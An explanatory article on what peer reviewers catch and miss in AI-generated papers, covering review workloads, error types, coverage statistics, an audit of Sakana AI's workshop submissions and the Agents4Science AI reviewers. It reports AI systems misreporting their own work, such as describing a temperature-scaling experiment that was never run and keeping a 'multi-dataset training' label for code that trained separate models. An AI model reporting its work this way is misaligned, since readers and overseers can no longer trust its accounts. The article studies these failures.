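# What Peer Reviewers Catch and Miss in AI-Generated Papers

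## What reviewers are given, and how their misses are counted

An AI-generated paper is a research paper whose experiments and text come mostly or wholly from an AI system. Systems built on large language models can now propose a hypothesis, write and run the code to test it, plot the results and write the manuscript. Since 2025, some of these papers have gone through peer review, in which a conference or journal asks other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it, and some have passed. Researchers who later examined the code, data and logs behind such papers found errors that the reviews had not raised. Comparing these findings with the reviews can show what peer review catches, but the comparison is easy to misread because it depends heavily on what the reviewers were given and how their misses are counted.

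### How much of the work is the AI's

Papers described as "mostly or wholly" AI-generated vary in how much people contributed. For the workshop submission in Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), people chose the broad topic and picked three generated papers to submit, but did not change the text or figures. Sakana AI contrasts this with another group, whose members wrote the related-work section, polished the language and fixed the citations and formatting by hand. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-led research, asked for an AI as sole first author and let people offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback as long as they documented their involvement.

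People also help an AI system when they choose which of its papers to submit, and reviewers can't tell from the text that they did. If a team generates many papers and submits its favourites, an acceptance is evidence about the team's taste as well as the system's ability.

At an ordinary conference, the reviewer may never learn any of this. NeurIPS, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences alongside ICLR and ICML, bars AI systems from authorship in its 2026 handbook because a person has to take responsibility for the content. An AI-generated paper submitted there would therefore list human authors. For 2026, ICLR asked authors to disclose any significant use of language models, but this informs reviewers only if authors comply.

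### How a paper gets accepted

*Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021) describes the usual review process at main conferences. Each paper goes to three or four reviewers on average, and authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Each reviewer gives the paper a numerical score and a second number for their confidence in that score. The authors can reply, and then a more senior researcher, the area chair, decides whether to accept the paper. The area chair also writes a meta-review, which CCN, a computational neuroscience conference, defines as a summary of the reviews and discussions with a recommendation on acceptance.

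In its retrospective on that year's review process, ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 each. They had from 10 October to 1 November 2025 to write them, according to ICLR's reviewer guide. Reviewers, who have other jobs, therefore had about five calendar days per paper. In the guide, ICLR asks them to allow sufficient time for reading but does not specify how many hours to spend on each paper.

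ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions and reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%. Authors withdrew about 5,000 of those submissions before a decision, and the conference removed several hundred for breaking its rules. It accepted 39% of the papers that remained.

*Workshops.* A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a main conference, and its review is lighter. The organisers do the meta-review themselves, and in the case Sakana AI describes, reviewers and authors had no back-and-forth. Sakana AI puts typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops of this kind and 20–30% for the main conferences. In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS contrasts its own standard with workshop submissions, where ideas may have only partial support or still be in progress.

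### What reviewers open

The artifacts of an experimental paper are its code, data, run logs and results files. In a manuscript-only review, the reviewer judges only the text, tables and figures, while a reviewer in an artifact-aware review can also inspect the artifacts while forming a judgement. *FARS* (2026), which presents a system that generates papers at scale, describes an artifact-aware review in which reviewers had each paper's code repository, experiment logs and raw outputs, on the grounds that an AI author's good faith cannot be assumed. An artifact audit usually comes later and only checks whether a paper's claims agree with its artifacts. For example, the audit in *ScientistTwo* (2026) compares the claims of generated papers with their code, empirical outputs and bibliography.

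In practice, reviewers at ordinary conferences work from the manuscript alone, though no rule limits them to it. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code but tells reviewers they need not read supplementary material. ICLR gives its reviewers much the same guidance, but suggests they check the supplementary material before asking the authors a question. The reply stage doesn't add much evidence. NeurIPS authors answer each review in text, cannot upload files, and may share a link to their code only if a reviewer has asked for it.

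Few reviewers seem to ask about code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked back at the 74 submissions they had handled as area chairs for recent computer-vision conferences. Sixteen included some code, but only two of the 48 reviews of those submissions mentioned it, both just to thank the authors for the effort. This is a small sample from one field, as they acknowledge, but a larger one seems unlikely to reverse the finding. Code is more common after review, when it can no longer help reviewers. Between 40% and 50% of papers accepted at the top conferences have public code.

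The material reviewers are given varies by field. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and 74% of them had submitted source code. The median paper had 18 code files and the largest had 8,285.

The time it takes to check code explains much of reviewers' reluctance to do it. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to check only the script that turns a model's outputs into the score in the paper. A short script took about five minutes, and a longer one with a custom measure took 45 minutes to an hour. These times don't include checking the code that trained the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues think checking all of a paper's code against its text is unlikely to work.

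### Four kinds of error

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can catch some errors but not others. Errors can usefully be sorted by the most easily obtained evidence that would expose them.

Reviewers can find *text errors* using only the manuscript. ICLR's guide includes an example review of a reinforcement-learning paper whose authors claimed their method kept certain values apart better than a rival method. The reviewer objected that their results did not show this. Anyone can make that objection by comparing the claim with the results.

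*Lookup errors* are those a reviewer can't catch without a source outside the paper. A reference to an article that doesn't exist looks normal, so a reviewer has to search for the article to find the error. ICLR ran an automated search of its 2026 submissions and found many with invented or badly garbled references. The search also produced many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper before the conference rejected it. False claims to be first are also lookup errors, because checking them requires knowing the earlier work.

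*Code errors* are visible only in the code or the logs, not in the text. The standard example is a model trained on its own test data, the examples its authors should have held back to evaluate it, so that its excellent score means little. Reviewers can sometimes detect this from the log alone. Suppose the authors state that they trained for ten passes over 50,000 images in batches of 100, which takes 5,000 steps. If the log shows 6,000 steps, each pass covered 60,000 images, and the extra 10,000 could well be the test set. Hicsonmez and colleagues recommend that reviewers make this kind of comparison.

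Reviewers can't find *rerun errors* by reading the code, however carefully. Suppose a team trains the same model ten times, keeps the best saved copy and supplies only that run's log. The code is sound and the log matches the paper. Only training the model again, preferably several times, would show that the usual result is lower. This is expensive, and one lower result wouldn't prove an error, because training involves chance.

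The class of a mistake can depend on what the authors disclose. Choosing the saved copy of a model by its test score is a rerun error if they don't disclose it, but it becomes a text error if they state it in the paper, or a code error if they provide complete training logs. Even complete logs would not reveal some faults, such as a program that looks up the right answers by each example's identifier instead of predicting them, or forgery of the logs themselves.

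Judgements of novelty and importance are not on this list, and an audit cannot settle them. NeurIPS asks reviewers to assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Artifacts can often show whether a paper's claims are well supported, which is part of quality, and a search can show that a method was published before. Whether a small change to that method deserves a place at a conference is a matter of opinion, and opinions differ widely. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and Kim and colleagues recount that each time one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that authors with one acceptance and one rejection in 2021 ranked the rejected paper higher about a third of the time.

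Rejecting a paper should not count as catching its errors. If a reviewer rejects a paper as unoriginal without finding the bug in its data loader, the bug should still count as missed.

### The coverage rate

The usual way to count is to run an audit and ask how many of its errors the reviews had also raised:

coverage rate = errors that both the audit and the reviewers found ÷ all errors that the audit found

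Counting misses requires a rule for when a review has raised the same problem as the audit. If the audit finds training on test data and a reviewer writes "the data split is unclear", a lenient counter scores a match and a strict one doesn't. The choice can change the result a lot. Kim and colleagues report that a second human reviewer recovers 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and also that the overlap between pairs of human reviewers is 3.1%. Both figures measure agreement between human reviewers of the same papers, so the gap has to come from how agreement was counted.

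In an invented example, a set of papers is known to contain 20 true errors. An audit finds 12 of them and the reviewers find 6. Three errors are on both lists, so the coverage rate is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. The table groups the errors by the evidence that exposes them.

| Evidence needed | True errors | Audit found | Reviewers found | Both found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or lookup | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
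| Code or rerun | 12 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

In real life nobody knows the 20. There is an old method for estimating it, called capture-recapture, which Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace to an 1896 attempt to count the fish migrating into a Danish fjord. Catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Then catch some more and see what share carry a mark. Here the audit's 12 errors are the marked fish. Half of the reviewers' catch, three out of six, carries a mark, so presumably half of all errors do, and the total must be 24:

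total ≈ 12 × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

That is too high, since the example has only 20 errors. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that whether one group finds an error doesn't affect whether the other does. If so, the audit would find 12 in 20 of the reviewers' errors, the same as its overall rate, and the two lists would share 3.6 errors on average. With an overlap of 3.6, the formula gives exactly 20. But the reviewers mostly read text while the auditors mostly read code, so their lists overlap less than they would by chance, and a smaller overlap raises the formula's estimate of undiscovered errors. If the reviewers never opened the code and the auditors looked at nothing else, the lists would not overlap and the estimate would be infinite.

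Epidemiologists know this bias because they use the same method to count disease cases from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too high when appearing in one source makes a case less likely to appear in the other, and too low when it makes the case more likely to. Testing for such a link requires at least three sources.

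The estimate can also be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method leads to underestimates in software inspection, where several people read the same document for faults. Pairs of AI reviewers, meaning language models prompted to write reviews, would probably lead to underestimates too, because they often raise the same points. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 21% between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% for people. Two AI reviewers who raise the same points may appear to have found nearly everything when they have actually missed the same problems.

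Three shared finds are also very few to base an estimate on. Chapman's widely used variant of the formula gives about 22 errors for the example. Webster and Kemp's exact formula for the average number of missed items, which assumes every total is equally likely beforehand, gives 40 missed errors, or 55 in all. Their formula for the spread around that average doesn't work with an overlap below four. Estimating text errors and code errors separately would help in principle, but the overlaps would then be two and one.

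The coverage rate is simpler than any of this, so people are more likely to take it at face value, which can mislead them in three ways.

Auditors miss errors too. In the example they missed 8 of the 20, and the reviewers caught three of those eight. The reviewers therefore caught 6 of the 20 errors, or 30%, rather than the 25% measured against the audit. With real papers the gap could be much larger, in either direction, and nobody would know. Auditors also raise false alarms, which inflate the denominator. Three false alarms in the example would have lowered the reviewers' measured coverage to 3 in 15, or 20%, even though they had missed no additional errors.

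The coverage rate excludes errors that only the reviewers found. In the example, these make up three of the six errors the reviewers caught, and coverage would still be 25% if the reviewers had missed all three. The rate can show how much an audit adds to the reviews, but not how much the reviews add to an audit. Reviewers who are good at spotting overclaiming or unfair comparisons get little credit when the audit concentrates on code.

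Errors within one paper are not independent, since one faulty data split can spoil a table, a figure and a sentence in the abstract. If five of the audit's 12 errors came from a single bug that the reviewers missed, counting them as one would raise coverage from 25% (3 in 12) to 37.5% (3 in 8), even though the reviewers caught the same three errors. A rate based on 12 errors from two papers is also less reliable than the same rate based on 12 errors from 12 papers, because it may reflect little more than one careless experiment and the three or four people who happened to review it.

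## The Sakana workshop paper: reviews and later checks

The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wrote three papers whose peer reviews can be compared with a later check of the code. Its developers submitted them to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and practical failures in deep learning. Their technical report on the system (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) includes all three papers in full, with the team's comments, code excerpts and most of the reviews.

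### The three submissions

The developers made several choices that the phrase "fully AI-generated" leaves out. They gave the system the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to ask for practical applications and got about twenty more. They picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the manuscript they liked best from each set of runs. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article on the same project, adds that the team selected for fit with the workshop, correct formatting, and code that ran and correctly implemented the idea. So people had looked at the code before any reviewer saw the papers. Yamada and colleagues were testing whether at least one paper could pass, so their one success in three doesn't measure how often the system's papers would pass.

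The team did not edit the chosen manuscripts, but they did prepare the data for one of them, a paper on detecting crop pests. They downloaded the images by hand because the system struggled to fetch such data itself, and they cut the dataset to a tenth of its size to save time.

ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment in advance. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The warning may have made reviewers more suspicious than usual, though those most hostile to AI-generated papers may have opted out.

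| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Developers, by workshop standards | Developers, by conference standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 | 2 |

All scores are out of 10. The first paper's average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, at a workshop that accepted 70%. The team then withdrew it, as agreed, and the organisers never did a meta-review. Sakana AI acknowledged at the time that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The paper did get past its reviewers, but it is only a reasonable guess that the workshop would have accepted it.

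The reviewer who gave a 7 reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. One of those who gave a 6 reported a 2, which on the workshop's scale means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. That review is two short paragraphs long. The third reviewer didn't respond when the team asked for permission to publish.

### What the successful paper tested

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who knows the digits and can add will work out 3+4 without having seen that sum before. Neural networks often struggle with this, and The AI Scientist-v2 proposed adding a penalty during training to help them.

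The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time. It first converts each character into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same wherever that character appears. The LSTM then updates its hidden state, a running summary of what it has read. After the last character, a final layer turns the hidden state into a single number, the network's answer. An answer within 0.5 of the true result counts as correct.

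Training adjusts the network to reduce a total loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The paper's penalty is the average squared change in the hidden state from one character to the next, and λ sets its weight. The idea was that a network whose hidden state changes only a little at each step would build its answer by adding pieces together, a simple kind of composition.

The system trained the network on 1,000 random expressions such as "3+4" and "7\*2", and tested it on 200 that the paper describes as unseen. Without the penalty, the network reached about 84% accuracy. Larger values of λ reduced the penalty term but did not improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. Results also got worse when the expressions used more operators. The paper concluded that such a penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalisation.

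The original plan included machine translation and two benchmarks for compositional generalisation, SCAN and COGS, but none of these appeared in the paper.

### What the reviewers and the developers found

The table lists the main problems that either group raised with this paper, and whether someone with only the manuscript could have spotted them.

| Problem | Raised by | Visible in the text alone? |
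|---|---|---|
| Little reason given why the penalty should help | Reviewers, and developers in passing | Yes |
| No transformers or other modern networks | Reviewers | Yes |
| Only synthetic arithmetic | Both | Yes |
| Weak link between the penalty and the tests with more operators | One reviewer | Yes |
| Penalty acts on embeddings, not on hidden states | Developers | No |
| Test expressions also appear in the training data | Developers | Enough for suspicion, not for proof |
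| Caption describes a plot of final loss as final accuracy | Developers | Yes |
| Network with 100% accuracy described as similar to the baseline | Developers | Yes |
| Baseline accuracy is 84% in the text but about 40% in the plot beside it | Developers | Yes |
| LSTM credited to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper | Developers | Only to a reader who knows the literature or looks it up |
| Wrong training settings listed, including dropout rates and values of λ | Developers | No |

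The reviewers' objections are mostly fair. One reviewer complained that the paper tested only one architecture, but an appendix gives results for a simpler recurrent network and for an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on particular parts of its input. In all these objections, the reviewers ask for more explanation, more kinds of network or more tasks. The seven false or misleading statements in the lower part of the table do not come up in either published review or in Yamada and colleagues' summary of all three.

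Reviewers could have caught three of the seven errors from the PDF alone, so the missing code doesn't fully explain why they missed them. The most serious of the three is the attention result. Its plot shows a test accuracy of 100%, well above the plain LSTM's, but the text describes the two as similar and speculates about "deeper architectural limitations". A perfect score on supposedly new combinations also suggests that the task may have been trivial or the combinations may not have been new. The plot is in the appendix, so some reviewers may never have looked at it.

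### The penalty in the code

Yamada and colleagues treat the confusion between embeddings and hidden states mainly as unclear writing and recommend different notation, but the problem seems more serious. A character's embedding doesn't depend on the characters before it, so a penalty on embeddings doesn't directly constrain how the LSTM combines characters, which is the paper's subject. The penalty makes the embeddings of adjacent characters, such as "3" and "+", more similar. In the extreme case, all characters would have the same embedding and the network could not do arithmetic. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking every embedding and enlarging the weights applied to them, which leaves the network's answers unchanged.

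The printed code contains a smaller mismatch that the team didn't mention in its review. The paper's equation sums the squared changes across all components of the hidden state, but the code averages them. With the code's default of 64 components, its penalty is 64 times weaker than the equation's for the same λ.

The reviewer who gave the paper its highest score, a 7, summarised its method as penalising large changes in the hidden state. The system had not tested that method, but the reviewer could hardly have known, because the equation and the text around it both refer to hidden states.

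### How much of the test set was new

The function that generates the data picks two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator. With *k* operators there are only 81*k* possible expressions, and the function doesn't prevent the same expression from appearing in both the training set and the test set. Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, using 1,000 training and 200 test expressions, and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

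To see what this does to a score, suppose the network has memorised a share *o* of the test items and gets a share *a* of the others right. Then:

measured accuracy = *o* + (1 − *o*)*a*

If *o* is 0.57 and the measured accuracy is 84%, then *a*, the network's accuracy on new expressions, is (0.84 − 0.57) ÷ 0.43, or about 63%.

But the 57% is probably a large underestimate of how many test items also appeared in the training data. With two operators, there are only 162 possible expressions. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss a particular one is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so about 99.8% of test items should appear in the training data.

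Yamada and colleagues don't explain how they got their figure, but they probably counted each shared expression once and then divided by the size of the whole test set, repeats included. The 200 test items include on average only about 115 different expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%. They mention digits from 0 to 9 at one point, but those would give about 63%, so the digits 1 to 9 in the printed code fit better. Using all four operators wouldn't have helped much, since about 95% of test items would still have been in the training data.

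If this is right, the average test set contained less than one new expression.

The formula above then needs a correction, because it assumes that the network gets every familiar item right. A network that had memorised 99.8% of the test set would score at least 99.8%, and this one scored 84%, so it must have failed on many expressions it had trained on. With *m* as its accuracy on familiar items:

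measured accuracy = *o* × *m* + (1 − *o*)*a*

When *o* is 0.998, the second term can contribute at most 0.2 percentage points. The 84% therefore comes almost entirely from *m*, which measures how well the network learned its training data, and *a* could be anything from 0 to 100%.

A suspicious reviewer could have worked out part of this from the manuscript. Ten digits, four operators and another ten digits make at most 400 expressions like "3+4", far fewer than the 1,000 in the training set. A thousand random draws would leave only about 33 of the 400 unseen, so 200 unseen ones would be hard to find. However, the introduction also mentions nested expressions, which would be longer and much more numerous, and only the code shows that there weren't any.

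### Whether the negative conclusion survives

Overlap raises scores, so it usually undermines papers that report success. This paper reported a failure, so its conclusion might seem safe even though its numbers are wrong.

Overlap also shrinks the measured difference between networks. If two networks do equally well on familiar items, the measured gap between them is (1 − *o*) times the gap on new items. Suppose the penalty improved accuracy on new expressions by 10 points. With 57% overlap, the measured improvement would be 4.3 points, not much more than the roughly 2.6 points by which a score of 84% on 200 items typically varies by chance. With 99.8% overlap, it would be 0.02 points, while a single test item is worth half a point. An experiment like that could not have detected a benefit, so its null result is not evidence that the penalty doesn't help.

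This holds only if the training and test sets used the same operators, as they did in the team's reconstruction. The paper claims that the test set had "increased operator complexity", and extra operators in the test set would have reduced the overlap. But even with the team's own figure of 57%, the comparison was weak.

A narrower result remains and may well be true: a penalty on embeddings did not help a small LSTM learn simple arithmetic, and sometimes hindered it. The broader claim about compositional generalisation may also be true, but the paper gives almost no evidence for it, because the penalty was not the one described and the test hardly measured generalisation.

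The team's follow-up test doesn't settle the matter either. They reran the code with the numbers 10 to 19, and accuracy fell from 100% to 56% for the network with attention and from 85% to 0% for the plain LSTM. They concluded that the original task was too simple for the network with attention, which seems correct. But if they kept the same two operators and sample sizes, more than 99% of the new test items were also in the training data, so the drop shows only that larger numbers are harder to learn.

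### The two rejected papers

Reviewers came closer to finding the hidden problems in the two papers they rejected. Both papers looked unfinished, with question marks in place of some citations, and reviewers of both pointed this out.

The label-noise paper was about how wrong labels in the training data affect a model's calibration, meaning whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for miscalibrated confidence, brought only limited improvements. One reviewer objected that the paper did not make the effect of temperature scaling clear, but had no way to tell that the result was invented. The system had written the code for temperature scaling but never used it. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the system had its earlier plans and code available while writing, and described a planned experiment as though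 it had carried it out.

Reviewers could not have caught some of the other errors in that paper from its contents alone. For example, the text gives 100 passes over the training data, but the experiments used 20 or 30. Other errors were visible in the paper, such as a starting accuracy of 85% in the text and 75% in the plot.

The pest detection paper had a similar problem. A reviewer who gave it a 3 could not tell what "multi-dataset training" meant, since the datasets had different numbers of classes. The code shows that the system trained a separate model on each dataset. The system had first written code to train one model on all of them, but that code failed to run, so it used a simpler version and kept the name. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 accepted the description and wrote that multi-dataset training could improve performance. The paper also gives the size of its main dataset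 as 25,126 images, although the experiments used about 2,500, because the developers had shrunk the dataset by hand.

In both cases, a passage that reviewers found unclear turned out to describe an experiment that the system hadn't run. By contrast, the successful paper defined its penalty clearly but incorrectly.

### The developers' verdict and the *Nature* article

The developers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference. They rated the successful one a borderline accept for the workshop and a borderline reject for the conference. They also called it technically sound, which is hard to reconcile with a test set made up largely of training data. They deserve credit for looking for these errors and publishing them, but the same team built the system, chose the papers and judged how much the errors mattered, and that last judgement looks generous.

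The *Nature* article of March 2026 describes the paper's achievement more carefully than the first announcement did. Its abstract refers to passing "the first round of peer review", though a figure caption still calls the paper accepted. Lu and colleagues list common failures of the system, including incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations, and leave the analysis of each submission to the supplement. In announcing the article, Sakana AI says the paper scored higher than 55% of human-authored papers, which is the same result as the top-45% ranking.

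The article also describes an AI reviewer, which the team used to score generated papers in bulk. The AI reviewer reads a paper's PDF, writes five reviews following NeurIPS guidelines and combines them into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The human figure, from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, was also 66%. The article acknowledges that the human and AI figures come from different sets of papers.

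The AI reviewer and human reviewers had equal averages but made different mistakes. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17% for humans, but it was much less likely to reject a paper that deserved acceptance. This matters because the article's evidence that newer models write better papers comes from this reviewer's scores. The reviewer reads only manuscripts, so its scores cannot show whether the code behind the papers has also improved.

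### Outside criticism and other AI-written papers

Early press coverage gave little sign of the problems in the code. Like Sakana AI's own announcement, The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* mentioned citation errors and used the misattribution of the LSTM as its example. That error affects the paper's conclusion less than any of the others.

*Nature*'s readers and the workshop's reviewers both relied on the developers to tell them what was in the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of hidden faults in AI systems that do research, argues that evaluations centred on the final manuscript are not enough for AI-generated research, because the manuscript may show no trace of faults in the method. It recommends that developers release their systems and keep thorough logs of each research run for others to inspect. The Sakana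 case supports this argument but also shows its limits, since reviewers missed errors that were visible in the manuscript.

The system is also old. It wrote the code for these papers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of this sort, but their work still needs checking. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which released expert reviews and logs from two case studies in 2026, found that agents could handle the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

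Less evidence is available about other AI-written papers. Sakana AI describes two partly AI-generated papers by another group in the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025, probably produced by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience. That group published its reviews, which on average recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. This is a competitor's account, but if it is accurate, the outcome was the reverse of that for Sakana AI's workshop paper, which received favourable reviews but no formal acceptance. Yamada and colleagues also cite Zochi, from the company Intology, as a system that works with some human oversight, but they report no reviews or code checks of its papers.

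## Agents4Science: what the AI and human reviewers found

Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, produced reviews of 253 papers, compared with three in Sakana AI's experiment, and its organisers made all the reviews public. AI reviewers scored every paper, and human experts read the highest-scoring ones. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account.

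### How the conference chose its papers

The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 of them as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored the other 253 from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Each of the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went to one human expert, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the 253.

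All this took under three weeks, from the deadline on 15 September to the decisions on 5 October, according to the conference's home page, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*. Agents4Science used NeurIPS's review guidelines but left out the author reply stage, so authors could not correct a reviewer who had misread their paper.

People did much of the work on some of these papers. Authors estimated the AI's share of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing, and in about 57% of submissions they put it above half at every stage. Papers with an AI share of at least 95% at every stage made up 23% of submissions but only 15% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human input. The difference could be due to chance, though, since about seven of these papers were accepted and eleven would have matched their share of submissions.

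Human reviewers read only the papers that the AI reviewers had scored well. Nobody knows how many of the other 174 an expert would have accepted, so the conference can show where AI reviewers were too generous but not where they were too harsh. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* describes a proposal by Matthew Gombolay, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, for an existing conference to assign papers at random to human or AI review and compare which led to more breakthroughs. That would remove the selection problem, but breakthroughs take years to recognise, and counting them would reveal little about the errors reviewers missed.

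### Calibration on old ICLR papers

Before the conference, the organisers tested the AI reviewers on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, for which they had human scores and decisions. They kept rewriting the instructions to raise the correlation between the AI scores and the average human score. All three models received the same instructions.

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It stays the same if one reviewer adds two points to every paper, so tuning for correlation doesn't make a lenient reviewer stricter. At best, the tuning could make the AI reviewers match ICLR's human reviewers, who rarely open the code, and they would then give high scores to the same papers with hidden bugs. The 2022 papers also predate ChatGPT, so they presumably lacked any faults specific to AI-generated papers.

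### How far the reviewers agreed

| AI reviewer | Mean score (253 papers) | Mean distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The correlation between two AI reviewers' scores averaged 0.48 across the three pairs. To get a feel for that number, suppose the scores follow a bell curve. Two reviewers whose scores have a correlation of *r* then prefer the same one of two random papers with probability

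½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

A correlation of *r* = 0.48 corresponds to agreement on which of two papers is better about 66% of the time. Human reviewers seem to agree with each other slightly less often. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer had scored one paper above another, a second reviewer shared the preference 61% of the time.

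The comparison favors the AI reviewers, though. Each model scored every paper at Agents4Science, whereas in the human figure, different people usually read the two papers, and some reviewers are harsher than others. The Agents4Science submissions probably also varied more in quality than those at an established conference, and reviewers agree more easily when the differences are large.

Even so, the AI reviewers often disagreed widely. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an unofficial analysis of the public reviews, found a gap of three points or more between the highest and lowest AI scores on 49% of papers. One paper got a 1 from GPT-5 and a 6 from Gemini. The AI reviewers stated a confidence of 5 out of 5 in all 751 of their reviews in the data, including those two, so their stated confidence was no help in deciding which review to trust. The human reviewers' confidence averaged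 3.5.

These counts are simple, but they may contain errors. The analyst explains in *Can AI replace human paper reviewers* that AI tools collected the data, analysed it and made the slides. The slides are wrong that the AI systems reviewed all 315 submissions. They also list an AI average of 6.0 for one paper, which is impossible if GPT-5 never gave more than 4, as reported elsewhere in the slides.

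A reviewer's average distance from the human scores doesn't measure how well it ranks the papers. Suppose human experts score five papers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. A reviewer who gives each paper a 3 without reading it is off by 0.6 on average. A reviewer who ranks the papers exactly as the experts do, but scores each one two points higher, is off by 2.0. So GPT-5's distance of 0.91 doesn't show that it judged the papers well, and Gemini's 2.73 doesn't show that it ranked them badly.

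Gemini's average distance of 2.73 from the experts' scores suggests that the experts were unimpressed. Gemini could not give more than 6, so if it never scored a paper below the expert, the experts' average was at most 3.27, well under the 4.0 a paper needed to reach them. Part of this drop would have happened with any second reviewer, because the organisers picked the 79 papers for their high AI scores, and some of those scores were high by chance.

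### One lenient reviewer and a threshold of 4.0

Three scores must total 12 to average 4.0. The AI reviewers' mean scores total 9.5, so a typical submission fell well short, and a paper's chances depended heavily on Gemini's score. The scores in this table are invented.

| Paper | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Goes to an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 | Yes |
| A, if Gemini gave a point less | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.67 | No |
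| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | No |

Paper A passes even though GPT-5 would reject it. Gemini's scores were on average 1.23 points higher than Claude's. Subtracting 1.23 from each of Gemini's scores would lower every paper's three-score average by 0.41, so any paper that passed with exactly 4.0 would have failed. The 4.0 threshold was therefore about as strict as a 3.6 threshold would have been if Gemini had scored like Claude.

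A lenient reviewer raises every paper's score by the same amount, which makes acceptance easier but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when one reviewer's scores are more spread out than the others'. Paper B ranks below paper A because Gemini scored A two points higher, while GPT-5 scored B only one point higher. But if GPT-5 rarely scores more than a point from its average and Gemini uses the whole scale, GPT-5's one-point difference may reflect just as strong a preference.

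This seems to have happened at the conference. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* reports that the papers' average scores ranked them in nearly the same order as Gemini's scores alone. The paper attributes this to Gemini's higher scores as well as their wider range, but only the range can have this effect. It proposes converting each reviewer's scores to a common scale, such as percentiles, before averaging them, which corrects for both differences.

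The two kinds of mistake also had different consequences. Papers like B got no further review, while an expert still read papers like A. The organisers rejected 31 of the 79 papers that reached that stage.

### What the AI reviewers caught

The AI reviewers were good at finding contradictions within a manuscript. In one medical paper, all three noticed that the abstract did not match the content. The paper named two different genes, SV2A and GRIN2A, as the best biomarker for predicting how patients would fare, and some figure captions contained impossible numbers. In another paper, an AI reviewer noticed that the text gave an R² of 0.0148 while a table gave 0.005. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, so the model explained either 1.5% or 0.5% of it. Someone would have to check the results files to know which figure is correct. Both are close to zero, so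 the mismatch matters mainly as a sign of carelessness.

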